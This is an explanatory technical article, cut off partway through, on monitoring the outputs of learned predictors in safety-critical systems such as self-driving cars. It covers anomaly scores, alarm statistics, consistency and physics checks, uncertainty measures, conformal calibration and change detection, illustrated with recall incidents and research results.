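# Detecting anomalous predictions from learned models in safety-critical systems, and reviewing them after incidents

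## What an output monitor does and why it is needed

A learned predictor is a model that engineers fit to data instead of programming by hand. A larger system uses its output, which may be the class of an object in a camera image, the object's position, its future path, or a patient's risk of sepsis. Cars, aircraft, robots and hospitals all use learned predictors where a bad output can hurt someone. An output monitor is a separate component that checks these outputs while the system is running. It has no access to the right answer, so it gives each prediction an anomaly score, which is higher when the prediction is less plausible, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

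Consider a self-driving car that predicts, ten times a second, where each nearby road user will be over the next three seconds. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a formal description of such a path predictor. The input is the positions of the neighbouring vehicles over the last H time steps, together with the map. The output is a position for each vehicle at each of the next L steps; in this car, L is 30. Three seconds later the car has observed where the vehicle really went, and its software can compute the average displacement error (ADE):

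ADE = (1/L) × Σ ‖predicted position at step ℓ − observed position at step ℓ‖, summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

If the prediction is off by 10 cm at the first step and by a further 10 cm at each later step, its final error is 3 m and its ADE is 1.55 m.

The residual is the difference between what the model predicted and what later happened. It is the best evidence of a wrong prediction, but most of it comes too late to act on. The car can check the first step of a predicted path after a tenth of a second, but if the danger lies in where a truck will be in three seconds, the car has to start braking well before then. The monitor therefore works mainly from what is available when the prediction is made. It checks whether the path requires an impossible acceleration, disagrees with the radar, or contradicts the path predicted a tenth of a second earlier. A prediction that is implausible on such grounds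 is an anomaly. An anomaly can still be correct, since cyclists do sometimes swerve across two lanes. A hazardous error is a wrong prediction that could lead the system to cause harm, and it can look entirely normal.

### Why testing beforehand is not enough

A monitor supplements the tests that engineers run on a learned predictor before they deploy it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why those tests are not enough. The model learns from examples, so testers have no complete specification to check it against. The inputs have so many dimensions that nobody can validate the whole range of operating conditions. Outputs are also hard to trace back to their causes. The model's own confidence score is not a safeguard either, because a neural network can return a wrong answer with a high score.

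Developers also often assume that the training data, the test data and the data in operation all come from the same distribution, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the closed-world assumption. On public roads that assumption fails sooner or later. In December 2023 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup jutted into the car's lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its software could mispredict the motion of a vehicle under tow in this position. The car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo judged the configuration exceptionally rare,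 but when it does occur, every car with the same software that encounters it is liable to the same error.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a related failure in San Francisco. An articulated bus pulled out in front of a Cruise car, and the rear section of the bus then hid the front section. The software kept inferring that the front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus. A software release ten weeks earlier had introduced the fault, so tests of the previous version could not have exposed it.

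Regulators also require monitoring in addition to testing. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment, and equip each vehicle with a data storage system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

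### Where a monitor takes its data

A monitor can use the predictor's inputs, its outputs, or its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys methods of all three kinds and concludes that no single monitor covers every risk.

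An input monitor can detect a blurred camera or dense fog before the predictor runs. It is worse at detecting subtle problems, and if it uses only the input, its result is the same whichever model makes the prediction.

Internal activations carry more information about how the model is handling a case. One method records the range of values that neurons in a hidden layer took during training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. Such methods often need a lot of computing power. They also need access to the network, which a company that buys its predictor from a supplier may not have. The European aviation regulator EASA nevertheless names the model's internal "situation representation" as a target for monitoring, alongside input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that input and output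 monitoring can miss cases where the image looks valid and the output is numerically confident, but the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

An output monitor is practical to add to an existing system because it needs neither the network's internals nor its training data, but it is weak at catching predictions that are confidently wrong. The Cruise collision probably involved such a prediction. Buses often move steadily forward, so a monitor that examined only the predicted path would likely have given it a low anomaly score. A monitor that also compared the path with the measured speed of the bus's rear section might have scored it higher.

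Access to a model's internals may not help engineers predict its failures better than they can from its outputs. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares the two approaches on two driving models, using small classifiers trained to predict, frame by frame, when a model would fail. The classifiers were measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. VAD plans the car's path, and a plan counted as a failure if it strayed more than 2 m on average from an expert driver's. A classifier with access to VAD's internal activations reached 0.868, while one with only the planned path, the driving command and the car's own state, such as its motion, reached 0.924. For LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around the car, the internals gave 0.780 and the outputs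 0.825. Adding the internals to the output-based classifiers brought no statistically resolved gain for either model.

This result has two limits. First, when Advani and colleagues also counted collisions as failures, a classifier given the planned path and driving command but not the car's state scored 0.815, below the 0.844 of one given the model's internals. The advantage came from combining the output with ordinary facts about the vehicle, so a monitor that uses only outputs may do worse than the headline figures suggest. Second, the best classifiers scored above 0.9 on heading errors overall, but all of them fell close to chance within sharp curves, where these errors are most common, because they had largely learned to tell turning from driving straight.

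### Operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

An alarm's meaning depends on what the designers built the monitor to detect. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and they tried out their scheme on a system that finds runways in landing images.

Some monitors check whether the system is within its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds or times of day for which engineers designed it. These monitors mostly apply fixed rules to extra sensor data such as position. Engineers can verify the rules and sometimes estimate how much a check helps. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which driving outside Germany makes up half of all use outside the intended scope.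 A check that detects 99% of that driving detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope use by itself.

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. Engineers check for this statistically. For example, they might model how brightness varies across the training images and flag any new image that is unusually bright or dark.

*Is this model likely to be wrong here?* Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input on which a given model errs out-of-model-scope. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) the correct one, the model's scope is the set

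D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

and everything else lies outside it. The definition suits classification. No predicted path matches reality to the millimetre, so for the car engineers would replace the equality with a tolerance, such as an ADE below 2 m. The scope belongs to one particular model. A retrained model has a different scope, even if the roads have not changed.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign lies within them, but the training data hardly cover it if only a few images contain it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings that engineers chose, which is a gap in the model.

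Guérin and colleagues show that a model can be right on inputs unlike its training data and wrong on inputs it was trained on. Much of the research on monitoring has nonetheless concentrated on out-of-distribution inputs, assuming that a model performs well on whatever resembles its training data and badly on the rest. One of their image classifiers was right on 93.7% of the original test images and on 80.4% after they brightened the images moderately. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. The same type of classifier also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

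They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the model's errors it would stop. The most favourable test used images of object classes that the model had never been trained to recognise, where any answer must be wrong. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most runs, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on distorted or deliberately manipulated images. Better out-of-distribution detection cannot catch the missed errors, because the simulated detector already identified every out-of-distribution image correctly.

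In driving, how well unfamiliarity predicts failure varies with the model. Advani and colleagues measured how unusual a model's internal image features were compared with those from training. This predicted failures no better than chance or barely better for VAD (AUROC 0.500 and 0.526), but reached 0.729 for LaneSegNet. A safety monitor should therefore be judged by the standard in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which is whether it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of how familiar the input is. Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning sign, particularly where nobody has examples of the errors that may occur.

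### Counting alarms and errors

Suppose the car drives for an hour and tracks one road user at a time, producing 36,000 predictions, and someone later determines which were hazardous errors and labels the rest acceptable. The counts below are invented.

| | Hazardous error | Acceptable prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| No alarm | 10 | 35,390 | 35,400 |
| Total | 40 | 35,960 | 36,000 |

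The detection rate is the share of hazardous errors that raised an alarm, which is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The other 10 are misses. Engineers often call them missed anomalies, which is slightly inaccurate because a missed error may have looked entirely normal. The 570 alarms on acceptable predictions are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable predictions that raised an alarm, which is 570 out of 35,960, or about 1.6%. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a hazardous error, which is 30 out of 600, or 5%.

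Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, nineteen of every twenty alarms are false, because acceptable predictions outnumber hazardous errors by roughly 900 to one. Some of the 570 false alarms will be genuine anomalies, such as the cyclist who really did swerve. These count as false alarms even though the monitor worked as its designers intended.

The table also doesn't show when the errors occurred. One misjudged bus produces ten wrong predictions a second, so all 40 errors could come from a single four-second episode. If the monitor missed the first 10 and caught the other 30, its detection rate would be 75%, but its first alarm would come a second late, after the car had travelled about 14 m at 50 km/h.

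### From alarm to investigation

Nobody has this table during operation. The log gives only the number of alarms and the number of predictions, and people have to work out the rest. When an alarm sounds, the system saves the prediction and the data around it, such as sensor readings and the car's response. A reviewer then judges whether the prediction was a hazardous error. Over time, these reviews split the 600 alarms into 30 hazardous errors and 570 false alarms. Hodge and colleagues add that developers should decide before deployment how to respond to an alert, including the immediate action and the steps to correct the underlying problem.

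An incident is an event that caused harm, broke a safety rule or came close to doing either. It calls for more than a review, so investigators reconstruct it from the recorded data and other evidence. Waymo escalated the two Phoenix collisions to its field safety process, developed a software update and had installed it on all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024. The collisions prompted that process, and the recall report mentions no alarm from a monitor.

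Reviewing alarms fills in only the top row of the table. The 10 missed errors are among the 35,400 predictions that raised no alarm, and the monitor's scores cannot identify them because all of those predictions scored below the threshold. Tests before deployment do not provide the number of missed errors either. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, developers can measure an out-of-scope detector's false-alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because they have no data set that represents everything outside the intended scope.

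When people tune a monitor using only its alarms, each change that removes false alarms raises the precision calculated from the log. The same change may also suppress later true alarms, but the log won't show this. To find missed anomalies, someone has to examine predictions that raised no alarm, perhaps starting with those that turned out to have large residuals, or learn of them from outside the monitor, through a passenger's complaint or a collision.

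## Scoring a single prediction

The simplest anomaly score compares one number from the prediction with a fixed limit. More complex scores use a second sensor, several copies of the model, or a record of the model's past failures. Each needs different data and misses different errors. Engineers can convert the score into a p-value, which links the alarm threshold to an error rate.

### Rules

For the path predictor in the car, one obvious rule concerns acceleration. The software takes three successive predicted positions x₁, x₂ and x₃, which lie Δt = 0.1 s apart, and computes

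a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Another rule limits curvature, the change of heading per metre travelled. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) limits acceleration to 8 m/s² and curvature to 0.3 per metre, a turn radius of about 3.3 m. The anomaly score can be the largest ratio of a computed value to its limit anywhere along the path, so a score above 1 means the path breaks a rule. Pedestrians need their own limits. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) caps pedestrians' speed at 10 m/s and acceleration at 8 m/s², but lets them change direction sharply.

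These rules need no training data, and an engineer can check them by hand. But they would trigger alarms almost constantly if applied to raw output. Abouelazm and colleagues tested a standard path predictor on recorded urban traffic and found that 89.1% of its predicted paths broke a limit at some step, as did 28.9% of the recorded paths of real road users. Baden and colleagues found recorded vehicle accelerations of up to 202 m/s², about twenty times gravity. Measurement noise is the likely cause, because the formula magnifies it. If x₂ is off by 4 cm, a changes by 2 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 8 m/s², which equals the limit. A predictor trained on noisy paths learns to reproduce the noise. The monitor therefore has to smooth the path first, or flag only violations that are large or last for several steps.

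A path can also obey every physical limit and still be wrong. Abouelazm and colleagues built a predictor that cannot exceed the acceleration or curvature limits, so the rules that check those limits would never raise an alarm. Its most likely path was still off by 2.27 m on average over six seconds, compared with 2.24 m for the unconstrained model.

A rule that uses the map can catch some of these errors. In 100 test scenes, 1.5% of the standard model's paths left the road. When the researchers changed the road layouts to unfamiliar but drivable shapes, the figure rose to 66%. If the monitor's map was correct, a rule that flags off-road paths would have raised few alarms on the original roads and many on the altered ones.

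Other rules compare successive frames. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) lists three: a detected object should also appear at nearby times, it should not appear and disappear rapidly, and three boxes should not overlap. Software can also flag a pedestrian four metres tall, or an object that changes from a truck to a bicycle within a tenth of a second.

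Vanished objects are harder to score, because a real pedestrian can step behind a van. *RoboProbe* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video of robots at work, counts an object as vanished only if it was seen at least five times and tracked for at least 12 frames. Its track must also end away from the edge of the picture, at least six frames before the video ends, with no other track continuing it. The software bridges gaps of up to six frames so that a brief occlusion does not count. In a car that processes ten frames a second, waiting six frames would delay the alarm by 0.6 s, in which the car travels about 8 m at 50 km/h.

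A shorter wait causes more false alarms from flicker. A detector that processes each frame separately can lose a visible object for one frame because of motion blur or a change of light (*Albireo*, 2026). The Albireo system keeps a recently confirmed object in its output for at most two missed frames, because longer periods left outdated boxes. A monitor that reads the object list after the missing object has been restored cannot detect the dropout, so engineers have to decide which stage of the software to monitor.

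Persistence rules can work well on objects that the detector has already found. For example, the rule-based FAME monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) flagged a nearby pedestrian who had disappeared from the detector's output. But these rules cannot flag a pedestrian whom the detector never found, because there is no earlier track to check against.

### Disagreement with a second source

Suppose the camera model places a truck 30 m ahead with a standard deviation of 1 m, while the radar places it at 34 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If their errors are independent, the monitor can divide the difference by its expected spread:

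score = |30 − 34| / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.6

If errors are normally distributed and both sources are working properly, a score this high would occur about once in 3,000 comparisons. The calculation requires realistic standard deviations and that both sources are measuring the same truck.

The method cannot detect errors that the sources share. If the camera and the radar both place the truck 4 m too far away, the difference between them is zero. Shared errors are especially likely when two models were trained on the same data or their sensors are in the same fog. Disagreement between two sources does not show which one is wrong, but it can still be a useful trigger for recording data. Adding modules helps only to a limited extent. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) represents a perception system as a graph and computes an upper bound on the number of faulty modules that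 its monitor can detect.

The second source can also be a physical model. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) computes the radar echo that a vehicle should produce if it has the position, size and heading estimated by a neural network. The software works out which edges would be visible, how strongly they would reflect, and how the spinning wheels would affect the signal. It then compares the expected and measured echoes by where the reflections lie along the vehicle's edges, how many there are, and how strong they are. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.

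Engert and colleagues used this check to correct the network's heading estimates on 1,192 real radar frames, improving accuracy by about 19%. This figure measures the benefit of correcting headings, not how many hazardous errors an alarm would catch. The check uses the same radar measurement as the network, so a corrupted measurement affects both. Because it starts from a predicted vehicle, it also cannot detect vehicles that the network misses altogether.

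### Comparing a driving model's reasoning with its path

Some recent driving models write an explanation along with the planned path, and a monitor can compare the two. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model. The model writes a short justification, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then plans the car's next 6.4 seconds.

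An explanation is a useful reference only if it is sound. Human annotators examined 150 explanations and rejected 50, mostly because they cited something that the camera images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. The annotators accepted 61 of 75 explanations for lane keeping, but only 16 of 42 for lane changes. For 26 of the 100 sound explanations, the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

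Yu and colleagues built three monitors to find those 26. The simplest uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to convert the explanation and the path into labels such as "turn left", then checks that the labels match. The second has a language model rate how consistent the explanation is with the path's coordinates, from 1 to 5, and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. The third, a lane-aware monitor, adds the path's distance from the centre of the lane.

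The lane information matters because a car that follows a bend moves sideways without changing lanes. In one case the model output a plan to nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, which matched the plan.

The table shows some of the results. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate, and a perfect score is 1. Here P and R are measured for inconsistencies rather than hazardous errors. The model Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

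| Monitor | Model giving the rating | Inconsistencies found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | none | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 2.9 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.8 s |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | not measured |

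Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 s. Jev almost keeps up, but it raises many more false alarms than the slower language models.

A path can contradict its explanation and still be safe. Annotators judged nine of the 100 paths unsafe, and seven of those contradicted their explanations. The best monitor flagged all seven, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths, so its precision for unsafe paths was 28%. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency monitor would miss them. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched their explanations. A simple check for road users within two seconds' driving distance flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and 33 safe ones.

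The monitor's results exclude cases whose explanations the annotators rejected, but nobody would remove these cases in operation. They contain eight of the 17 unsafe paths found across all 150 cases, so the results leave out almost half of the unsafe paths. The monitor also lacks data on other vehicles, so it cannot reliably check whether a path satisfies "keep distance to the lead vehicle".

### The model's own uncertainty

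A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over the classes c

If the probabilities for car, truck and bicycle are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Calculating the entropy takes almost no compute and requires only the model's output.

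High entropy can be perfectly appropriate, though. When a car approaches a junction without signalling, a good path predictor should give both directions substantial probability. An ensemble helps to tell this kind of uncertainty from the model's ignorance. Engineers train several models separately, run them on the same input, and compute

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

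If two models both give left and right 50% each, both terms are ln 2 and the disagreement is zero, because the predictions match even though each is uncertain. If one model gives left 100% and the other gives right 100%, the average prediction is again 50% each, but the individual entropies are zero, so the disagreement is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For predicted positions, engineers can use the variance between the models instead. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than training several models. It runs one network many times with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary. With either method, making ten predictions takes roughly ten times the computation of making one.

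None of these scores catches an error on which the model is confident and the ensemble agrees, and such errors are common enough to matter. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) used simple consistency rules on video and found wrong detections with confidence at the 94th percentile of all detections. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* excluded errors that hand-written rules had caught and still found others with confidence as high as 95%. A monitor that flags only low-confidence predictions would miss all of these errors. It also has no score for an object that the detector never reported.

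Ensembles have done poorly at recognising unfamiliar driving scenes. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares several methods on Shifts, a driving dataset whose test scenes include cities and weather absent from the training data. One established uncertainty method reached an AUROC of 52.8% with a single network and 52.1% with five, barely above chance. The test measured how well methods detect unfamiliar scenes, not wrong predictions, but it gives little reason to rely on an ensemble as the only monitor.

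### Scores learned from past failures

If engineers have enough examples of a model's errors, they can train a second model to predict them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They ran YOLOv8 on about 64,000 images in which people had already been marked, and counted an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it.

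Their monitor compares two descriptions of each image. One comes from the detector's internal features, and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on a much broader task. The monitor converts each description into a list of 64 numbers, u and v, and computes their cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Training increases the similarity s for safe images and decreases it for unsafe ones. A low s triggers the alarm. The monitor also sensibly tends to reject an image when either model's output is close to random, because two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, which makes s low.

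With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs scored between 65.1% and 65.5% on the same test, hardly better than no monitor. This is strong evidence for training a monitor on actual failures when the images resemble the training data. However, the 84.5% excludes the rejected images, which the car still has to handle and which contain many of the people who are hardest to see.

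The benefit shrinks on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six new kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. Zimmermann and colleagues' own results do not support the claim in their conclusion that the monitor also achieves 85% on new visual domains.

A learned failure predictor needs images with every person marked, access to the detector's internals, and enough computing power to run DINO alongside the detector. Each time engineers retrain the detector, they also have to collect its new errors and retrain the predictor. The results can also be much weaker. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the internal activations of a 3D object detector over several frames. Its strongest version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half of the failures, and 50%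 when set to catch 80% of them.

### Testing the predictor on the recent past

The residual would be the best score for a predicted path, but it is available too late. De Vita and colleagues instead compute it for a prediction whose outcome is already known. In the Shifts data, the car has five seconds of history for each vehicle, and the monitor predicts the second half of this history from the first. It reuses the path predictor's encoder, the part of the network that summarises the scene, so only the added output stage, or decoder, needs training. This training requires no labelled failures.

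The obvious score would be the loss L, which measures how badly this prediction fits what the vehicle really did. On Shifts it was useless, with an AUROC of 51%. De Vita and colleagues use the gradient of the loss instead:

S = ‖∂L/∂h‖

Here h is the set of numbers entering the decoder's final layer, roughly the network's internal summary of the scene. The score measures how strongly the loss, which depends on the observed motion, reacts to small changes in h. It reached an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. The whole computation took 3 to 4 milliseconds in a separate simulator test.

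In that test, a simulated car sometimes crashed. One second before impact, the score separated crashes from safe drives with an AUROC of 96.1% at intersections, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative. At roundabouts, the figures were 95.8% and 91.1%. For merging traffic, two simpler methods did as well as the score.

On another dataset, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to recognise them. They report AUROCs of 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar paths often had *lower* gradients than the familiar ones. They suspect that training failed to converge because so much data had been removed. A monitor that flags high scores would then raise alarms on the wrong paths, so engineers need to check on realistic examples whether unfamiliar paths score higher or lower before they use the method. The method will also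 miss a vehicle that behaves normally for five seconds and then swerves, because nothing in its history is hard to predict.

### The conformal p-value

An acceleration ratio of 1.4, a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a gradient of 12 have no common scale, and none of them tells an engineer how often an acceptable prediction would look just as strange. Conformal prediction supplies that information for any score. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure. Engineers fix the scoring method, apply it to a calibration set of n acceptable predictions that played no part in its design, and store the scores. For each new prediction, the monitor computes

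p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

Suppose the calibration set contains 999 acceptable path predictions, and four of them score higher than the new prediction. Then p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.005, it will flag at most 0.5% of acceptable predictions on average.

This follows from ranking the new score among the n calibration scores. If the new prediction is acceptable like the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, so it is among the k largest with probability k/(n + 1). Without ties, p is at most k/(n + 1) exactly when the new score is among the k largest. Ties can only make p larger and alarms rarer. In the example, k is 5 and the probability is 5/1000.

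The p-value compares the prediction with acceptable ones. It contains no information about hazardous errors, and it is not the probability that the prediction is right. A score drawn at random would also give valid p-values, but it would flag hazardous errors no more often than acceptable predictions. If the calibration set mistakenly includes some hazardous errors among the acceptable cases, their high scores raise later p-values and suppress alarms.

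The number of calibration cases limits how small p can be. With 999 cases, the minimum is 1/1000, so even the strictest possible threshold allows an average of up to 36 false alarms in an hour of 36,000 acceptable predictions. To lower that limit to one an hour, the engineers would need at least 35,999 cases.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration scores and the new score would be just as likely in any other order. Sensor data from a moving car often violate this assumption because consecutive frames look alike. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) point out in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* that such time-correlated inputs are not exchangeable. A thousand frames from one drive may contain little more information than a handful of separate frames. One random frame from each of 999 drives comes much closer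 to meeting the assumption, at least when the new input is a random frame from a new drive under the same conditions. Cai and Koutsoukos also warn that scoring a single input tends to produce many false alarms, which is one reason to accumulate evidence over time.

Operating conditions can also differ from those in the calibration set. If night driving made up 10% of the calibration set but makes up 50% of operation, engineers can give each night case a weight of 5 and each day case a weight of 0.56 when they compute p. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the guarantee is no longer exact when the weights are estimates. Weighting cannot help with situations missing from the calibration set.

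Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate across situations. Suppose 90% of predictions are made by day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 10% at night, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, as guaranteed, but a driver who works nights gets eleven times as many false alarms per prediction as one who works days.

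The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, while a fleet of cars normally uses only one. With 999 independent cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate for a particular set will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe corrections that make the bound hold for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but they also reduce the number of anomalies caught.

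### Calibrating on unsafe cases

The methods above limit false alarms. To limit missed alarms, engineers can calibrate on unsafe cases instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. In its example, the pilot applies full rudder in one direction and then the other, for one second each. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the pilot should get a warning at least 0.25 s before that.

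Feldman and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 unsafe flights, along with a number of safe ones. Their monitor uses the last three measurements, taken 0.05 s apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead. Its score is

s = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe example) − (squared distance to the nearest safe example)

A low score means danger. The monitor also computes a score for each of the 50 unsafe flights, taken 0.25 s before the limit was reached, and sorts them from lowest to highest. To keep the miss rate at or below ε, it sets the threshold at the score in position

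k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

where N is the number of unsafe flights, and it warns the pilot whenever s is at or below that score. For ε = 10%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. A new unsafe flight is equally likely to fall into any of 51 positions among the other 50, and the monitor misses it in the top five. The miss rate is therefore at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

For ε = 2%, k is 50, so the threshold is the highest of the 50 scores. The monitor misses a new unsafe flight only if its score is higher than all of them, which has a probability of 1/51, or 1.96%. For ε = 1%, k would be 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the monitor can guarantee a 1% miss rate only by always sounding the alarm. A useful 1% bound requires at least 99 unsafe cases, and a 0.1% bound requires 999.

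As with false alarms, this is an average. If engineers calibrate a fixed score on 50 independent unsafe cases and use the highest one as the threshold, the true miss rate still has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of exceeding 5%.

In tests with ten separate sets of 50 unsafe flights, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen bound. A simple method that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the 0.5 g limit was the only alternative that distinguished safe from unsafe flights as well. The nearest-example score is worth its complexity mainly where nobody can write the safety limit as a formula. The bound applies to a real aircraft only if that aircraft behaves like one of the simulator's random variations. Engineers rarely have hundreds of real accidents to calibrate on, so for most systems they will have to calibrate the bound on simulated or staged cases, and it won't cover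 kinds of failure that nobody thought to simulate.

A monitor calibrated on acceptable cases raises an alarm when the p-value is small, because the prediction is unlike those cases. Feldman and colleagues calibrate on unsafe cases, so a small p-value means that the flight is unlike the dangerous ones and the pilot can continue.

With enough examples of failures and non-failures, engineers can calculate one threshold that keeps false alarms within their limit and another that does the same for misses. A single threshold can do both only if the score separates the two groups well enough. For *TRIM*, catching 99% of failures meant a false-alarm rate of at least 92% in every version tested. No calibration method can fix this, because changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

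## Detecting a change across many predictions

A monitor that scores each prediction separately throws away evidence. Suppose a camera slips slightly out of alignment and every path the car predicts becomes a little worse. To put the errors on a common scale, the monitor converts each one to a standardised residual:

x = (error − usual mean error) / usual standard deviation

If the ADE averages 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, an ADE of 1.1 m is one standard deviation above average (x = 1). If errors are normally distributed, about 16% of ordinary predictions are at least that bad, so an alarm at x = 1 would go off too often to be useful. But if errors are also independent, ten ordinary predictions in a row would all be at least that bad only about once in 100 million sets of ten.

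Testing each prediction separately also raises more false alarms. If each acceptable prediction has a 0.1% chance of raising one, and a minute of driving involves 600 independent predictions, the chance of at least one false alarm in that minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%. After ten minutes it is 99.8%. Requiring stronger evidence for each alarm reduces the false alarms, but as Hennhöfer and colleagues point out, it also causes the tests to miss genuine anomalies.

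### The cumulative-sum detector

The cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total that starts at zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the total drift back towards zero while errors are ordinary.

The formula comes from comparing two explanations of the data. Let f be the probability density of the errors before a change and g the density afterwards. In its general form, which Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, use as their starting point, the detector adds ln(g(x)/f(x)) at each step. This is positive when the new error fits the changed distribution better. If x is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises from 0 to δ, then

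ln(g(x)/f(x)) = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

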